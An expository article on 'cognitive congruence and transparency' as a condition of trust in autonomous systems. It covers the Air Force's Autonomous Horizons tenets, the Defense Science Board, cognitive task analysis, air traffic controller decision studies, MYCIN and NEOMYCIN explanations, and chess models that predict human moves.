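# Cognitive Congruence and Transparency as a Condition of Trust in Autonomous Systems

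## What the requirement says and where it comes from

Cognitive congruence and transparency is a proposed design requirement for autonomous systems, the machines and software that people allow to choose how to reach a goal. Congruence means that the system breaks a problem down and solves it much as a skilled person would. Transparency means that a person can understand the system's reasoning and actions, no matter how much they differ from a person's. Transparency is accompanied by traceability, which means that a person can follow a given decision back through the data, assumptions and steps that produced it.

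*Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) lists the requirement as the first of four "tenets of trust". Greg Zacharias, Chief Scientist of the US Air Force from 2015 to 2018, intended the book for senior Air Force leaders and for the researchers who would build the systems. The Air Force's university press published it with a disclaimer on the copyright page that the opinions and recommendations are the author's alone and do not necessarily represent the views of the Air Force or the Department of Defense. The tenet is therefore a recommendation and binds neither the leaders nor the researchers. Designers would have to meet it, and operators, commanders and testers would have to judge whether they had.

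### Autonomy, trust and trustworthiness

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, distinguished autonomous systems from automated ones. An automated system follows rules that permit no deviation. For example, a modern jetliner's autoland system, which performs one well-defined task, is automated. An autonomous system can put together different courses of action and choose among them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The Board's definition of autonomy covers both software that plans or advises ("autonomy at rest") and robots and vehicles ("autonomy in motion"), so the tenet applies to a planning program as much as to a drone.

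Zacharias and colleagues quoted this definition but adopted no formal one. They wrote that a commander would like to tell such a system what to do, what not to do and perhaps why, without saying how. Much of the difficulty with trust starts with that omission, because the operator cannot tell from the orders how the system will carry them out.

They borrowed their definition of trust from one that the organisational researcher Roger Mayer and two co-authors published in 1995. One party trusts another when it is willing to be vulnerable to the other's actions because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. The degree of vulnerability depends on the setting. If an autonomous forklift fails in a warehouse, a pallet may fall off. A failure in combat can kill people, and an adversary is also trying to cause one.

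Trust in this sense is a state of the person, whereas trustworthiness is the system's actual fitness for the reliance people place on it. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may withhold trust from a sound system because they have no means of assessing it, and may trust a system that does not deserve it. Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not.

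Zacharias and colleagues illustrate calibration with a simple chart, adapted from work that Kelly and colleagues published in 2003. Reliability runs along the horizontal axis and trust up the vertical one, which gives four quadrants:

| | Low reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Overtrust: the operator misses the system's errors | Appropriate trust |
| **Low trust** | Appropriate distrust | Undertrust: the operator leaves a useful system unused |

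Their cases of overtrust come mostly from aviation. In one, a DC-10 touched down about halfway along a runway at Kennedy Airport, some 50 knots over its target speed, probably because of a faulty automatic throttle. The crew, who apparently weren't watching the airspeed, didn't notice. They also cite the first death in a Tesla running on its driver-assistance system, in 2016. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the car driver's overreliance on the automation and the truck driver's failure to yield, but it added that the system's design had allowed the car driver to disengage for so long, which suggests that calibrating trust is partly the designer's job.

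Zacharias's 2016 slides, *Autonomous Horizons*, which share their main title with the later book, include an accident that is close to an example of undertrust. Two aircraft collided over Germany in 2002. Their onboard collision-avoidance systems had issued instructions for one crew to descend and the other to climb. A controller who did not know this told the second crew to descend, and they believed the controller. Zacharias reasonably lists the accident under conflicting intentions within a team, but it also shows people disregarding a correct instruction from a machine.

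Where the tenet belongs depends on the grounds on which people trust a system. A standard scheme in automation research lists three such grounds: performance, process and purpose. Máté and colleagues credit the scheme to John Lee and Neville Moray, and Lee returned to it with Katrina See in a much-cited 2004 review. Performance is what the system does, and how reliably and predictably it does it. Process is how the system works, which Máté and colleagues describe as "understandable algorithms". Purpose is what the designers built the system for.

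The tenet concerns a system's process rather than its proficiency. Zacharias and colleagues take from Lee and See six attributes that raise people's trust: competence, dependability, integrity, predictability, timeliness and the reduction of uncertainty. They remark that all six are closely related to proficiency, the subject of their previous chapter, and then turn to further barriers that proficiency does not remove. Process and proficiency overlap in predictability, which they define as the operator's having a good mental model of the system's behaviour. An operator could get such a model from a long track record or from knowing how the system reasons. Knowing how the system reasons matters most in situations the track record doesn't cover, such as when an adversary creates one that nobody has tested.

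### From a barrier to a tenet

The tenet began with a slide about barriers to trust, on which Zacharias listed the lack of "analogical 'thinking' by the machine", with neural networks as his example. By "analogical" he meant analogous to a person's thinking, not reasoning by analogy. The next barrier on the list was low transparency and traceability, by which he meant that the system cannot account for its own decisions.

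He proposed a separate remedy for each barrier. For alien thinking, he advised designers to match the system's high-level structure to the way people divide up the problem and, "if possible", to have it handle knowledge much as human problem-solvers do. His example was two models from different fields that had converged. In the engineer Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean and projects what they will do next. The Joint Directors of Laboratories model, which engineers use for combining sensor data, moves similarly from objects to situations to likely consequences. The example shows that the idea was still modest, since congruence required only that the stages match, and the machine could compute in any way within each one.

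He proposed countering opacity with explanation engines and overviews at different levels of detail. If the system cannot explain its reasoning, he argued, the human teammate should be able to "drill down and trace it". He also warned that systems that seem too human can lead people to credit them with abilities they lack.

The Defense Science Board's report, published in June 2016, described a similar barrier in more detail: the lack of "human-analog sensing and thinking by the machine". Zacharias was still waiting for the report when he made his slides, but he had evidently seen some of its thinking, since one of his back-up slides carries the Board's name and its advice on building trust. A machine with different sensors and data sources from its human teammates may be working from different assumptions about where it is and what is going on, even before any reasoning starts. If it uses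 deep neural networks or optimisation methods, its "reasoning" may also take a strikingly different path from a human decision-maker's.

The Board treated poor auditability as a separate barrier. An auditable machine can keep an unalterable, comprehensible record of the reasoning behind its decisions and actions, and communicate it afterward. The Board wrote that a machine "must be auditable" and made no exception for machines that think as people do.

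The Board's remedies also differ from Zacharias's. Its chapter on trust recommended transparency and traceability, systems that monitor their own condition and limits, training records that operators could read much as they read a colleague's service history, and joint rehearsal of missions. The Board never advised designers to make machines reason like people. In its technology forecast, it expected transparent decision logic in the near term and listed "shared mental models" between people and machines as a long-term possibility. Zacharias and the Board agreed that differences between human and machine thinking are an obstacle to trust, but only Zacharias proposed making the thinking alike.

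By 2019 the two remedies had become one tenet. As Zacharias and colleagues word it, the system at a high level "operates congruently with the way humans parse the problem", so that it approaches and resolves the problem "in a manner analogous to the way a proficient human does". Whether or not designers can achieve this, there should be "some means for transparency or traceability", so that the human can understand why the system made a given decision or took a given action. The other three tenets are situation awareness, good human-system integration (especially natural interfaces), and joint teaming and training.

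They argue for congruence on the grounds that trust can suffer when a system approaches a problem in a way no human would, because people worry that the approach "may be faulty or unvalidated". This reason concerns what people worry about, not whether the approach is actually faulty. An operator who has no other check on a method may well treat its familiarity as a sign that it is sound, and that sign is useful if the human method is sound and the machine really follows it. If either condition fails, congruence raises trust without making the system more trustworthy, and the operator moves towards the overtrust quadrant.

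### Signs and frames

The tenet is short, and most of the theory behind it is in a section of a few pages, where Zacharias and colleagues define congruence as the degree to which the system and the human "possess correspondence in their underlying cognitive representations and processes". They present it as an extension of an older idea in psychology, the consistency of beliefs within one person. Leon Festinger described the absence of that consistency in 1957 as cognitive dissonance. This is a large extension because a person tends to feel a clash between their own beliefs, while an operator gets no comparable warning that a machine has interpreted the situation differently.

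They worry about a failure of joint "meaning making", in which two members of a team face the same events and take them to mean different things. Their example comes from Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot maker iRobot, who described self-driving cars among human drivers and pedestrians. People in traffic follow unwritten rules. If a partly automated car breaks those rules, bystanders will probably blame the person using it, and if the car is fully autonomous, they will blame the car.

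The book's account of meaning combines theories from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. Peirce held that an object or event has meaning for someone who interprets it as a sign of something else. Minsky proposed in 1975 that people remember stereotyped situations as structures he called frames. The upper levels of a frame hold what is always true of that kind of situation, and the lower levels are slots filled by the details of the particular case. A frame determines which data count as relevant, but surprising data can force a change of frame.

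Together, the theories imply that what a sign indicates depends on the frame. In the book's example, a traffic jam means being late for work to someone on the morning commute, and being late for dinner or a film to someone on the way there. An assistant with the wrong frame would warn the wrong people even if it perceived every car correctly.

So the system and the human need a common frame. The book lists three ways in which two parties who share a frame can read a situation, but it gives no examples. The commute can illustrate them, with a driver and a navigation system that both frame the trip as a journey to work.

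- They interpret the same thing as the same sign. Both detect the line of stationary cars, and both conclude that the driver will be late.
- They interpret different but correlated things as the same sign. The driver sees brake lights, the system receives data on falling traffic speeds, and again both conclude that the driver will be late.
- They interpret different and unrelated things as different signs. The driver sees an open road and expects to be on time. The system has received notice of a closed bridge and predicts a delay. The two are now in conflict and have to resolve it.

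The second case allows for the Board's point about sensing. A machine can perceive the world through quite different instruments and still be congruent if its data lead it to the same meaning within the same frame. The third case shows that two parties can share a frame completely and still disagree, and congruence alone does not show which of them is right.

This theory also leaves part of the tenet unsupported. The definition covers both representations and processes, and the tenet concerns process, since it requires a system to solve the problem as a proficient human does. But the argument is almost entirely about representations. It explains why a team needs a common frame, which is the stated meaning of "congruent representations", but gives no comparable reason why the steps from frame to decision should resemble a person's. A navigation system could know that a trip is a commute and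 then search millions of routes in a way no driver ever has. That system is congruent enough for the argument from frames, but it may not satisfy the wording of the tenet, unless "at a high level" means that only the frame has to match.

The book also doesn't explain how to establish that two parties share a frame. Zacharias and colleagues acknowledge that the challenge is to define, at the right level of abstraction, "exactly what is frame or context" and how a system and a human could share it. A designer using the tenet as a specification would therefore have no definition of its central term.

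### "Whether or not" and "and/or"

The book contains more than one version of the requirement. Where Zacharias and colleagues state the tenet in full, in the introduction, in the chapter on trust and in the recommendations, they call for transparency or traceability "whether or not" the system is congruent. The version in the recommendations also softens the first half, with an "if possible" before the call for congruence. In the executive summary and the closing list of recommendations, the same item has shrunk to "cognitive congruence and/or transparency" of decision-making. (Two diagrams shrink it further, to "cognitive congruence", presumably to fit the box.)

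Under the full wording, designers must always provide traceability and should achieve congruence if they can. Under the short wording, either is enough, so traceability can substitute for congruence.

| The system is | "Whether or not" | "And/or" |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent and traceable | Passes | Passes |
| Congruent, not traceable | Fails | Passes |
| Traceable, not congruent | Passes if congruence was out of reach | Passes |
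| Neither | Fails | Fails |

Most of the disagreement is in the second row. Suppose a contractor delivers a planning system that demonstrably works through a problem as an experienced planner would, but keeps no record from which anyone could reconstruct a particular plan. The contractor has met the requirement under "and/or" but must still provide the trace under "whether or not". The third row matters less. A contractor who could have built a congruent system but chose a traceable one has done enough under the short wording but not under the full one.

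The substitute reading has some support. The book introduces transparency as contributing to trust even when the system's approach differs from the human's, which makes it sound like the remedy for a lack of congruence. People also work this way with one another, often accepting a colleague's judgement without asking for reasons when they share the same training.

The full wording is still better supported. It appears wherever the paper spells out the tenet, while "and/or" appears only in one-line summaries. The paper's theory also favours it. In the third of its three cases, two parties with a common frame reach conflicting conclusions. The driver expects to be on time and cannot settle the matter with the navigation system without learning about the closed bridge. That takes a trace, even though congruence is already in place. A trace is also needed after an accident, because a system that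 reasons like a proficient human can presumably make a proficient human's mistakes, and an investigator will want to know which one it made. The paper notes objections from the AI researchers Peter Norvig and Yann LeCun that designing for transparency may reduce performance or may not matter much, but it answers that in many applications being able to understand and correct a decision matters more than optimality.

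The "or" in "transparency or traceability" joins two different properties. The section on transparency links the first to understanding how the system works and the second to being able to trace any decision it makes. An operator can have either without the other. For example, an operator may know in general how a route planner weighs fuel against time but not why it turned north this morning, or may have a complete log of this morning's computation but be unable to read it. Neither is enough for the tenet's stated purpose, which is that the human understand the rationale for "a given system decision or action", because general understanding doesn't extend to the given decision and nobody understands anything from an unreadable log.

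To judge the traceability half, an evaluator would therefore take one decision and try to follow it back. The congruence half is harder to judge because the evaluator needs an account of how a proficient human parses the problem, to compare with how the system does. The book does not supply one. Zacharias and colleagues also observe that people carry out the same task in several ways, by visualising it, by talking it through, from rote memory or from first principles, and that they change their approach as they become more expert. Proficient people may therefore parse the same problem in several ways, and someone has to find out which ways before a designer can build a system to match.

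## Finding out how proficient people solve the problem and building it in by hand

A designer who wants a system to parse problems the way proficient people do has to decide who counts as proficient. In 1981 the psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser gave 24 mechanics problems from a physics textbook to eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had taken one mechanics course. They asked each person to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. The undergraduates mostly grouped the problems by the objects involved, such as springs or ramps. The doctoral students grouped them by physical law, so a spring problem and a ramp problem went together if conservation of energy solved both.

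The two groups had different frames for the same page of text. A designer who interviewed only the undergraduates would build a system that looks for springs. The result also complicates the tenet, which requires congruence with a proficient human but is justified by the operator's worries. If the operator is a beginner, a system that sorts problems by conservation laws may look arbitrary to the person whose trust the designer wants.

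### Getting the reasoning out of people

Cognitive task analysis is the study of how skilled people think through a job. The analyst reads about the job, picks experts, draws out what they know, turns that knowledge into a model such as a diagram or a set of rules, and checks the model against new cases or other experts. Most of the difficulty is in drawing out the knowledge, and the two best-known methods produce different kinds of information.

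The critical decision method, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying fire commanders, relies on the expert's memory. The expert chooses a difficult incident they had handled and recounts it without interruption. The interviewer and the expert then put the events on a timeline and mark the points where the expert could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, expected and wanted to achieve, and whether any other action came to mind. Finally, the interviewer asks what would have happened if the facts had been different, for example if the smoke had been another colour or a beginner had been in charge.

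Studying how proficient people solve a problem yields cues, expectations and goals, which are close to the contents of one of Minsky's frames. Klein's fire commanders mostly described recognising a type of fire and acting on the first workable plan they thought of, so a designer who assumed that experts compare several options would have built in the wrong process.

A think-aloud protocol captures reasoning while it happens. The expert works on a case and says whatever comes to mind. The analyst transcribes the recording, cuts it into short segments and labels each one as a goal, an observation or an inference, to recover the order of the steps. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who wrote the standard defence of the method, distinguished between voicing thoughts and explaining them. Voicing thoughts may slow people down, but it leaves the sequence of thoughts largely unchanged. Asking people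 for reasons changes the process under study because it makes them think about things they would otherwise have ignored.

Think-aloud protocols record the order of steps more reliably than an interview about last year's fire. They capture little of the recognition that Klein's fire commanders relied on, because it often happens too fast to put into words. They are also hard to collect from people who have to talk as they work, such as air traffic controllers.

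Both methods depend on what people can report, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet the shoppers picked the rightmost pair far more often than the leftmost. None of them gave position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory of why anyone would make it.

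Ericsson and Simon answered that such questions are about causes that never entered the person's attention, whereas in a think-aloud protocol the person reports only thoughts that did. That seems a fair defence of the method, but it means the expert can report only a series of thoughts, and the designer still has to infer why one led to the next.

### How far controllers agree with one another and with themselves

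Another approach is to record what experts do instead of interviewing them. This suits air traffic control, where every decision leaves a record. If two aircraft are on course to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other, a controller has to intervene, usually by turning one of them.

*An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, by Borst, Westin and Hilburn, describes the first steps of a European project that extracted strategies in this way. Participants directed simulated traffic by hand while the software logged their commands, so that the researchers could later replay a person's own solutions as though a machine had proposed them. They rotated the map and renamed the exit points to stop participants recognising a repeated scenario.

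The preliminary trial had only three retired controllers and two students, but it suggests that people who are proficient at a job today may not be proficient at the job a new system creates. The controllers let aircraft get too close in half of the scenarios, and the students never did. The controllers had a lower-resolution screen, which may explain part of the gap. They were also sceptical of the new display, which the students already knew.

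Guleria, Tran and colleagues, in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies*, collected far more decisions from even fewer people. They gave two controllers the same simulated conflicts in a sector of Singapore's airspace and broke each solution down into five choices: which aircraft to turn, when, in which direction, how far off its track, and where to rejoin its route.

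| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts resolved | 612 | 571 |
| Turned the aircraft farther from the crossing point | 432 (71%) | 248 (43%) |
| Average time left when the turn began | 6.62 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Average greatest distance off track | 10.98 nautical miles | 16.07 nautical miles |
| Average separation achieved | 8.49 nautical miles | 8.82 nautical miles |

Both controllers kept nearly the same safety margin, but controller A acted later and moved the aircraft less. A system that copied controller A would be congruent with only one of these two competent controllers.

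The same controller can also solve the same conflict differently on different occasions. Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015), in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, suspected this because controllers in an earlier experiment had rejected replays of their own solutions in almost a quarter of cases. In the new experiment, nine trainees and five experienced controllers each faced the same conflict four times, mirrored and mixed with decoy scenarios. Two aircraft approached each other at right angles and at equal speed. Without intervention they would come too close after 104 seconds, and the controller could turn either aircraft left or right.

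Westin and colleagues counted a person as consistent if he or she made the same choice in at least three of the four runs. That is an easy test to pass when there are only two options. The last column of the table therefore gives the number who would pass if all 14 people flipped fair coins. (It assumes that everyone changed only the heading, as they did in 50 of the 56 runs.)

| Same choice in at least three of four runs | Participants who passed | Expected from coin flips |
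|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft, what kind of command and which direction | 3 of 14 | about 3 |
| Whether the turned aircraft goes in front of the other or behind | 11 of 14 | about 9 |
| Which aircraft ends up behind | 8 of 14 | about 9 |

The group was no more consistent in choosing the exact command than coin flips would be. Six people, however, made the same choice between front and behind in all four runs. This stricter test gives better evidence of a habit, since coin flips would produce about two such people. The six included four of the five experienced controllers but only two of the nine trainees. Even they disagreed with one another, as four always went behind and two always went in front.

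Timing varied too. Eight participants made their first move within the same 15-second window in every run, while the other six were spread over 22 to 35 seconds. This matters when designing an adviser, because advice that arrives after the controller has acted is useless.

The study probably makes controllers look less consistent than they are at work. Westin and colleagues deliberately made the two aircraft interchangeable, so some of the variation may reflect indifference. They suggest that controllers can agree on the traffic pattern they want while disagreeing on the commands that produce it. Eight people were consistent about which aircraft ended up behind, and seven of them chose the same one, which gives the suggestion some support. Agreement on the pattern would also fit the tenet, which asks for congruence only "at a high level". A designer could build in the preferred pattern and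 let the machine choose the commands.

As with the stockings, what participants said in a questionnaire at the end of the study did not fully match what they had done. Westin and colleagues showed them a picture of the conflict and asked how they would solve it. Four said they would send the first aircraft behind the second, and nobody explicitly proposed sending the second behind the first. Yet in the simulator, 34% of the solutions had turned the second aircraft right, behind the first. A designer who relied on the questionnaire would have missed one of the most common solutions.

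### MYCIN and what its trace left out

The oldest way to build an expert's reasoning into a system is to write it as rules. The best-documented case is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and antibiotics. Its rules came from medical experts. For example, Rule 009 identifies an organism as *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8, if it stains gram-negative and is round.

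The 0.8 is a certainty factor, the strength of belief in the conclusion if the conditions are definitely true. If they are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies this factor by the certainty of the weakest condition. If the stain is certain (1.0) and the shape has a certainty of 0.9, the rule supports *Neisseria* at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a second rule supports *Neisseria* at 0.5, it closes half of the remaining gap to 1, and the total is 0.72 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.86.

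MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected every rule whose conclusion concerned the organism's identity. Each condition in those rules became a new goal, with its own rules, until the program reached facts it had to request from the physician. It stored a "history tree" of the goals it had pursued, the rules it had tried and why any of those rules had failed.

The physician can move around this tree with two commands, WHY and HOW. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program prints the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection also did not come from the hospital,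 there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up a level and shows that the family is needed to identify the organism. HOW moves down to the source of a finding, which is Rule 027 for the finding about oxygen and the physician's own answer to question 11 for the gram stain.

This provides much of the traceability that the tenet requires, since the physician can follow a conclusion back to rules and data. The developers did not aim for congruence of process. Scott and colleagues wrote that such a system "need not be a psychological model", as long as it used knowledge similar to a human expert's and reached similar answers.

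William Clancey, one of the developers, then tried to teach medical students with the same rules, in a tutoring program called GUIDON. He expected this to be straightforward, but it wasn't, and he explains why in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article.

MYCIN's rules did not include the reasons behind them. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. That reason appeared nowhere in MYCIN, so the WHY command could not retrieve it. The reason matters in practice as well as in teaching, because a physician who knows it can prescribe the drug anyway if the infection may kill the child.

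The trace also could not show why the questions came in a particular order. Some of the order was deliberate. A rule about patients on steroids first checked that the infection was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then whether the patient was taking steroids. Whoever wrote the rule was working from the general to the specific but never recorded that plan. Other parts of the order were arbitrary, because MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order in which people had entered them. A student would find no logic in the order in which it asked, in one consultation, about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcoholism, infection in hospital, throat and ear infections, removal of the spleen and burns.

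Clancey concluded that MYCIN was severely limited as a teacher of problem-solving because it did not reason like a person. Its trace accurately recorded the program's steps, but students still could not learn from it how to approach a patient. This supports the case for congruence, but teaching is a harder test than trust because a student has to be able to reproduce the reasoning, while an operator may only need to check it.

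Clancey also found that physicians who believed and followed a rule very often could not explain why it was correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. They had stopped thinking about the intermediate steps because those steps rarely changed from case to case. This complicates the tenet, because an accurate copy of an expert's reasoning would skip the same steps, and anyone who traced a decision back would find no reason where they most wanted one.

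Clancey wrote a demonstration program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating them to the stages of an infection. For the rule on alcoholism, it explained that the patient's defences are weak and that breathing in secretions can carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs. He did not think the diagnosis itself should follow those stages, because physicians often work out how an organism entered the body only after identifying it. Clancey (1993) later called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales" in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. They help a later reader see why someone wrote a rule, but they do not prove the rule correct.

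### Rebuilding it around a physician's strategy

NEOMYCIN was an attempt to add the missing strategy. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger separated the general procedure for making a diagnosis from the structure of the problem, the links between findings and diseases, and ordinary facts about the world, all of which MYCIN's rules had mixed together. The procedure came from protocol analysis. *The Operators of Diagnostic Strategy* (Clancey, 1984) describes the program as a model of one physician's diagnostic reasoning within a limited area of medicine.

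NEOMYCIN's procedure consists of tasks, such as grouping and refining the current hypotheses, and "meta-rules" that say how to carry them out without mentioning any particular disease. One meta-rule, applied after the one for common causes, is to pursue the unusual causes of a disease. If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the causes labelled "unusual" and pursues each in turn. A low white-cell count would be evidence for some of them, but NEOMYCIN first asks more broadly whether anything has weakened the patient's defences, as a physician would.

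Because the strategy was written down, the program could print it. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives an example in which NEOMYCIN asks whether the patient has been in hospital recently. When the user asks WHY, the program replies that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking generally into the patient's medical history, and that it still has general questions to ask. MYCIN would typically have printed the rule it was trying to apply.

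This solved the problem of order but not of reasons. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of explanation in such systems, illustrates the difference with a program that diagnoses a dead car engine. A strategic explanation is that the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there. A deep explanation is that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor, and a program also needs a causal model of the engine to provide it.

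Making NEOMYCIN congruent with just one physician took a lot of manual work. To reorganise the old rules, the developers needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what the parts of each rule were for. Clancey warned that the more orderly scheme could leave experts having to classify their own knowledge, which would take patience, tools and a good deal of help.

### Cognitive architectures and the limits of hand-building

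NEOMYCIN's developers devised their scheme for diagnosis, whereas a cognitive architecture is more general. It is a program that embodies a theory of how the human mind works. The program stays the same from task to task, and the modeller adds the knowledge for each task. Two of the best known architectures are ACT-R, from John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University, and Soar, created by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom.

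ACT-R keeps facts in one memory and skills in another, as condition-action rules, and only one rule can fire at a time. Take the two crossing aircraft. The modeller gives ACT-R the goal of resolving the conflict and two rules that both apply, one for turning an aircraft behind the other and one for turning it in front. Each rule has a utility, a number that rises when using the rule leads to success. ACT-R adds random noise to both utilities and fires the rule with the higher total. If d is the amount by which the utility of "behind" exceeds that of "in front", and s is the size of the noise, then

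P(behind) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d / (√2 · s)))

When d equals √2 · s, the model turns the aircraft behind the other about 73% of the time, so it can represent a controller who has a preference but doesn't always follow it. ACT-R also assigns a time to each step, about a twentieth of a second for an ordinary rule, so a modeller can check the predictions against people's response times. When Soar's knowledge doesn't favour either option, by contrast, it can set up a subgoal to work out which is better and then store the result as a new rule.

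These architectures come closer than MYCIN to satisfying the tenet, because they commit the modeller to a process as well as a body of knowledge. But someone still has to supply the knowledge. TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft in a large US exercise in 1997, needed more than 5,000 rules. Each new rule can interact with the existing ones, and people who didn't write a rule have trouble changing it safely. Clancey found that even a single term in MYCIN, "significance", had gradually come to cover two different ideas. The program still performed correctly, but the rules became harder to understand and modify.

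Rules also fail in cases their writers did not anticipate. A fungal meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because unusual winds had carried the organism there. Clancey argued that a physician could make sense of this by understanding how infections spread, while MYCIN had only its rules.

Perception is probably the hardest limit. Rule 009 requires a round organism, and a person had to look at the organism and type its shape into MYCIN. An autonomous aircraft has nobody to do this, and experts who recognise a shape at a glance can seldom write down how they do it. Even with only two controllers to model, Guleria and colleagues avoided writing rules and trained a separate model on each controller's recorded solutions.

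## Training a system to decide as people do

Guleria and colleagues could do without the rules because a machine-learning system needs only examples. The designer supplies recorded situations and what people did in them, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters until its outputs are close to what the people did. Nobody has to explain a decision, so it no longer matters that experts are poor at reporting their reasons. But the records don't include people's reasoning, so training does not require the system to reach the same answers in the same way.

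### Predicting chess moves

The free chess site Lichess has a record of over a billion games played by people and gives every player a rating. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used these games to build Maia, a neural network that predicts the move a person will make rather than choosing the best one. Maia is based on the design of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, but it learns from human games instead. The researchers trained nine versions on 12 million games each, one for every 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900 (the average on Lichess is about 1500). The network takes in the current position and the last six moves by each side, and outputs a probability for each possible next move. Training raises the probability of the move the person played.

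The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the network's top choice is the move the person made. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine and the computer champion at the time, matched people's moves 33–41% of the time. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, reached at most 46%. The Maia networks scored between 46% and 53%.

Chess sites usually weaken an engine by limiting how far ahead it searches. A weakened engine loses to weaker people, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that it doesn't play like them. Stronger versions of Stockfish predicted moves better than weaker ones for players of almost every strength, while each Maia model predicted best for players near the band it had trained on. So a machine can perform at a person's level without making that person's decisions. Maia came closer to making them, and it also predicted serious mistakes better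 than Leela did.

One finding suggests that Maia does not choose moves the way people do. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let it search through possible continuations before answering, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Chess players do look ahead, so the more accurate version of Maia omits a step that people take. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) makes the related objection that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a move.

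Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced the latest version, Maia-3, and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from Lichess games:

| Model | Description | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | Separate networks, using the one nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | One network for all ratings | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's general language model | 53.7% |
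| Allie | A language-model design that its developers trained on human games, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | One network, which also sees the seven previous positions | 57.1% |

Allie scored slightly lower without search (55.7%), so a search that suits the task can help a little. *Maia-2* (2024) introduced a single network because the separate networks for different rating bands became much less accurate outside their own bands. It takes both players' ratings as input, so it can adjust its prediction when a strong player faces a weak one.

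Much of the later improvement seems to come from information about the player's circumstances. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when they added the previous positions, presumably because recent moves reveal a plan. *Otter* (2026) adds both the history of the game and the time on the clock. In the paper's own test, the full model matched 55.23% of moves, while a version given only the position matched 47.61%. The best prediction for a position therefore seems to depend on whether the player is in the middle of an attack or short of time.

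Monroe and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on games that Leela had played against itself. The resulting network raised Leela's playing strength by more than 100 rating points. They conclude that human compatibility and performance need not conflict, which is fair as a claim about the design. But they needed two networks, and the games each was trained on determined whether it predicted people or played to win.

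Maia-3's score of 57% is closer to the maximum than it sounds, because no model could reach 100%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. Similarly, the air traffic controllers did not always repeat their own solutions. Without knowing the highest possible score, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 43% is noise and how much is human reasoning that Maia-3 has missed.

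Modelling one person is harder still. According to *Matilda* (2026), further training on a single player's games can add 4 to 5 percentage points, but it takes at least 5,000 games. A newer method needs only about 20 because it starts from players the researchers have already modelled. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports a gain of just 0.5% from tuning Maia-2 to individual players, and treats this as a sign that move-matching is a poor measure of style.

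### Learning from controllers' solutions

Air traffic controllers produce far fewer recorded decisions than chess players, and an adviser that copies them must also keep aircraft apart. Reinforcement learning can combine the two aims. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each result, and changes its behaviour to earn more. The designer can include controllers' solutions in the reward, for example in this simple form:

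reward = −(penalty for lost separation) − a × (extra distance flown) − b × (difference from the controller's solution)

If b is zero, the program is rewarded only for finding a short, safe route. As b grows, its solutions move closer to the controller's. It can also practise on conflicts that no controller has solved, since the first two terms still apply. The result is strategic conformance, the field's term for a match between the system's solution and the one the operator would have chosen. The reward compares only solutions, so it does not train the program to weigh the alternatives as a controller would.

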